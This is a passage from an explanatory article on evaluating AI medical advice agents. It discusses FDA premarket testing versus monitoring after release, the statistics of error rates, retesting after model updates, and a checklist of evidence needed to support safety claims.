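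Critics of long premarket testing say that delay harms patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Stinson's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) points to lower costs, better access and more consumer choice, and gives the example of Doctronic, an AI service that handles prescription refills in Utah.

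Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring after release covers the current version and the people who use it. It adds that the cost of a premarket study can bankrupt a small company. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

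People already ask chatbots about their health without waiting for approved products. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to HMP Global. Holding back a carefully tested agent may leave them with a less tested one. This is a good reason to compare the agent with consumer chatbots, but the chatbots' popularity is not evidence that they are safe.

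Suppose that 100,000 people a month would use an agent, and that each month it would get 50 people to hospital who would otherwise have waited too long. Delaying its release by a year would then leave 600 people without timely care. But finding no serious errors in 98 patients is compatible with up to 3,000 serious errors a month among those users. That upper limit falls to 50 a month only after about 6,000 patients without a serious error. The true number may be far below the limit, so someone who weighs the most likely outcomes would release the agent sooner than someone who wants protection against the worst.

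Relying on monitoring is easiest to justify when mistakes are minor or a clinician will soon catch them. It is hard to justify for unsupervised advice about emergencies unless the developer can find out what happened to patients. SymptomAI's researchers learned of a professional diagnosis for only 9% of participants, and a company less interested in finding out might learn of fewer.

Supervised release is a sensible compromise because some patients benefit while evidence accumulates. The FDA's TEMPO pilot goes further by exempting certain digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Whether such a scheme protects patients depends on how quickly it can detect harm and withdraw a product.

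### What a model update does to earlier evidence

Evidence applies only to the version tested. Replacing the underlying model can change every question the agent asks, and changes to its instructions, safety filters, information sources or screen design can also affect its behaviour. When another company supplies the model, the behaviour may change without the developer doing anything. Innolitics recommends negotiating a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes.

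In the US, a predetermined change control plan lets a company agree on certain updates with the regulator in advance. Under the FDA's clearance letter to UpDoc, changes consistent with the plan don't require a new submission, but a major change to the intended use does. Each planned change must leave the fixed dosing logic intact, and UpDoc must pass all its software tests afterward.

That plan treats new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as user interface improvements. This may be acceptable when patients mostly report glucose readings. In a diagnostic interview, though, a new language could change what patients disclose and how well the agent understands them, so the agent needs new tests with people who speak that language.

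| What changed | What to rerun | New evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or safety filters | Past failures, cooperative patients and mild illnesses | A small sample, if questions or advice change |
| Underlying model | The full set of simulated tests, several times each | Yes, including new pairs if simulated scores will feed into the estimate |
| Language or patient group | Tests built for that language or group | Yes, from that group |
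| Software around the model | Handovers, interruptions and closed conversations | A short supervised trial, if patients would notice the change |
| Model that plays or judges the patient | The old agent with the new patient or judge | No, unless the human comparison relied on the old one |

A developer who has to update both the agent and the simulated patient should change one at a time.

Transcripts from the previous version of a system can reduce the number of conversations clinicians need to review. Suppose the previous version advised 3,000 patients, and the new version, given the same conversations, offers different advice in 60. Clinicians can concentrate on those 60, plus a sample of the rest in case both versions made the same mistake. But this tests only how the new version interprets a finished conversation. The new version would have asked different questions, and the transcripts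 don't show how patients would have answered them.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA's paper describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for changes in patients or performance. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, and how those agents should be evaluated.

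Estimating an error rate requires a random sample, because complaints and automatic alerts miss many errors. If clinicians read 300 random conversations a month and find no serious errors, they can rule out a rate above 1%. After ten months and 3,000 conversations with no serious errors, they can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, provided the agent has stayed the same and the clinicians catch every error. If the company replaces the model every three months, clinicians read only 900 conversations per version, enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 300.

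Transcripts also make it possible to measure the remaining distribution shift directly. Take the invented agent that is right for 90% of patients who volunteer a key symptom and 50% of those who don't. The developer expected 45% to volunteer it, for a score of 68%. If only 30% do so after release, the expected score is

0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 50 = 62%

The developer can spot this drop in accuracy before learning any final diagnoses, but still needs outcomes to confirm it, because the agent may also be less accurate than expected within each group. The same comparison works for language and the mix of complaints.

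Measuring outcomes requires contacting patients, and missing replies can make the result very uncertain. If 400 of 500 patients reply and four report a harmful delay, the rate among those who replied is 1%. The rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how many of the 100 non-responders were also harmed. Telephoning a random sample of the non-responders, or checking their records with permission, is often more useful than sending the questionnaire to thousands more people.

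The developer should also decide beforehand what will trigger action, who can switch the agent off and what patients will use instead. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted in MedTech Dive, thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but says this is "not always happening". A hospital that buys an agent should therefore put the monitoring duties in the contract and keep enough access to transcripts to do its own checks.

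### A checklist

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated patient is accurate | A check of each statement against the case file, including planted errors | Ratings of how realistic it seems |
| The simulated patients vary realistically | A comparison with real patients who have similar illnesses | Many different names and biographies |
| The agent has a particular fault | One plausible simulated conversation that clinicians have reviewed | A low average score |
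| One agent is better than another | Simulated results, with the ranking repeated in people | A lead with the patients one agent trained on |
| Patients disclose what the agent needs | Conversations with intended users, checked by a clinician's interview | Patient actors who know the case |
| The advice is correct | Real patients, with a final diagnosis or urgency level decided independently of the agent | A high score on exam questions |
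| Patients understand the advice and act safely | Patients' own explanations, then follow-up | A clear and polite transcript |
| Serious errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | At least 3,000 relevant patients without one, and a reliable way of noticing errors | No safety stops in 100 chats |
| The agent works for a particular group | Enough members of that group to meet the pass mark | A good overall average |
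| The agent is better than usual care | A trial against what patients would otherwise use | A study in which everyone uses the agent |
| An updated version is still safe | Repeated simulated tests and new evidence from people where behaviour has changed | The old version's results |
| The agent remains safe in use | Random review of conversations, with follow-up of patients | An absence of complaints |
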